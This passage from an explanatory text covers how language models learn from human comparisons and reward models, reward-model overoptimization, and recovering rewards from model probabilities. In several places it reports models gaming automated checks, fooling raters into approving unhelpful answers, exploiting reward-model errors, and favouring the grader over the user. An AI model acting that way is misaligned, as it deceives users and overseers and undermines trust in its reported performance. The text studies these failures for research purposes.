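Developers of language models use several of these ideas, usually without a formal game. A model first learns to predict ordinary text and then to imitate example answers, both of which are forms of behavioural cloning. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. For tasks such as coding, automatic checks can provide the score instead, which allows the cheating described earlier.

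Developers also write principles for their models. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, describes faithfulness to intent as the foundation. It says that models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and that instructions are ordinarily the clearest evidence of what people value. Inverse reward design similarly treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

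A training program can't optimise a word such as "care" directly. Someone has to turn it into examples or grades, and a model may learn something other than care from them. OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. But Jose and Stastny's experiments suggest that a model may explain a principle well and still not follow it.

### Comparisons and demonstrations

Fitting a reward model to comparisons is closely related to IRL, since both infer a reward from people's choices. The standard model of comparisons is the exponential formula from maximum-entropy IRL applied to two options. If $w_r$ is 1, Plan B is 1.50 euros cheaper than Plan A, so a driver who compares them should prefer B about 82 per cent of the time. An analyst who observed that share could calculate $w_r$ from it.

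Learning from demonstrations takes more computation than learning from comparisons. In the models Baur and colleagues set out, the probability of a demonstrated action depends on how well the expert could have done with every other action, so the computer has to estimate the value of acting well from each state onwards. For a comparison, it needs only the total rewards of the two options shown.

Comparisons can also cover behaviour that a good demonstrator would never produce. A careful driver won't demonstrate dangerous driving, but can say whether a near miss is worse than a ten-minute delay. But the person judging has to recognise what matters. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, which rewards deception. They also note that training a model to produce one highly rated answer at a time makes it less likely to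 ask what the user meant.

### Optimising a learned reward too hard

A reward model is also a proxy, and a language model can exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which they used 90,000 to train smaller reward models and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and used the gold model to check the results.

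One way to optimise is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far this selection moves the language model from its original behaviour. It is about 2.4 for the best of 1,000 answers and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. The gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 and 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the program picks the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 reduces it to 1.16, although the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

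Choosing the answer with the highest score partly selects for answers that the reward model overrates. If its errors were only well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the learned one but wouldn't fall. It did fall, so there is a further problem, such as larger errors on unusual answers. The problem was no worse with a larger language model. The gold scores of models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the models' original behaviour, whereas Pan and colleagues found that larger networks failed abruptly.

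More comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved, in a simplified model, that the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on how far the model may move from its original behaviour, measured as $d^2$. Raising $K$ much above $\log M$ brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

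The tests used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and a gold model with 70 billion parameters. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, this 500-fold increase in data raises it by only about 40 per cent. In the main test, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain and $\log M$ for 99.0 per cent, so the exact form is uncertain. A straight line in $M$ accounted for only 57 per cent.

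Both experiments used a model in place of people. They measure how well a reward model copies its judge, but not any difference between what the judge approves and what people really want.

### Recovering rewards from language models

Imitating expert text may already amount to a kind of IRL. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, fine-tuning a language model on expert answers is equivalent to one IRL method. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to the next token $a$, a word or part of a word, after the text $s$. Then

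$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = R(s,a) + v(s') - v(s),$$

where $s'$ is the text with the new token added. The terms in $v$ cancel along a whole answer, apart from those at its two ends, just like the toll and its refund. The log-probabilities therefore give a reward for every token, which the method measures against a baseline and uses for further reinforcement learning. A human rating usually covers a whole answer and doesn't show which parts of it were good. But a reward recovered this way can only reflect what was in the expert text, including the experts' mistakes.

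The recovered reward can also take a form that people can read. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a reward function as code to explain expert trajectories, then improve the code by evolutionary search. They tested it on simulated robots, simple instruction-following tasks and Android phone tasks. Policies trained on the recovered rewards performed well compared with imitation and with reinforcement learning on the true reward. An engineer can check such code for a missing crash penalty, which is nearly impossible in a neural network. The code may still be only one of many rewards that fit the expert trajectories.

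This ambiguity matters most when researchers want to find out what a trained model is optimising. They can apply the formula for expert text to any language model's own probabilities, but the resulting reward always fits because it largely restates the model's behaviour. If pleasing the user and pleasing the grader led to the same answers in training, researchers can't tell from those answers which goal the model learned. Højmark and colleagues' test can reveal whether the model favours the grader over the user, but it doesn't recover a full reward function.
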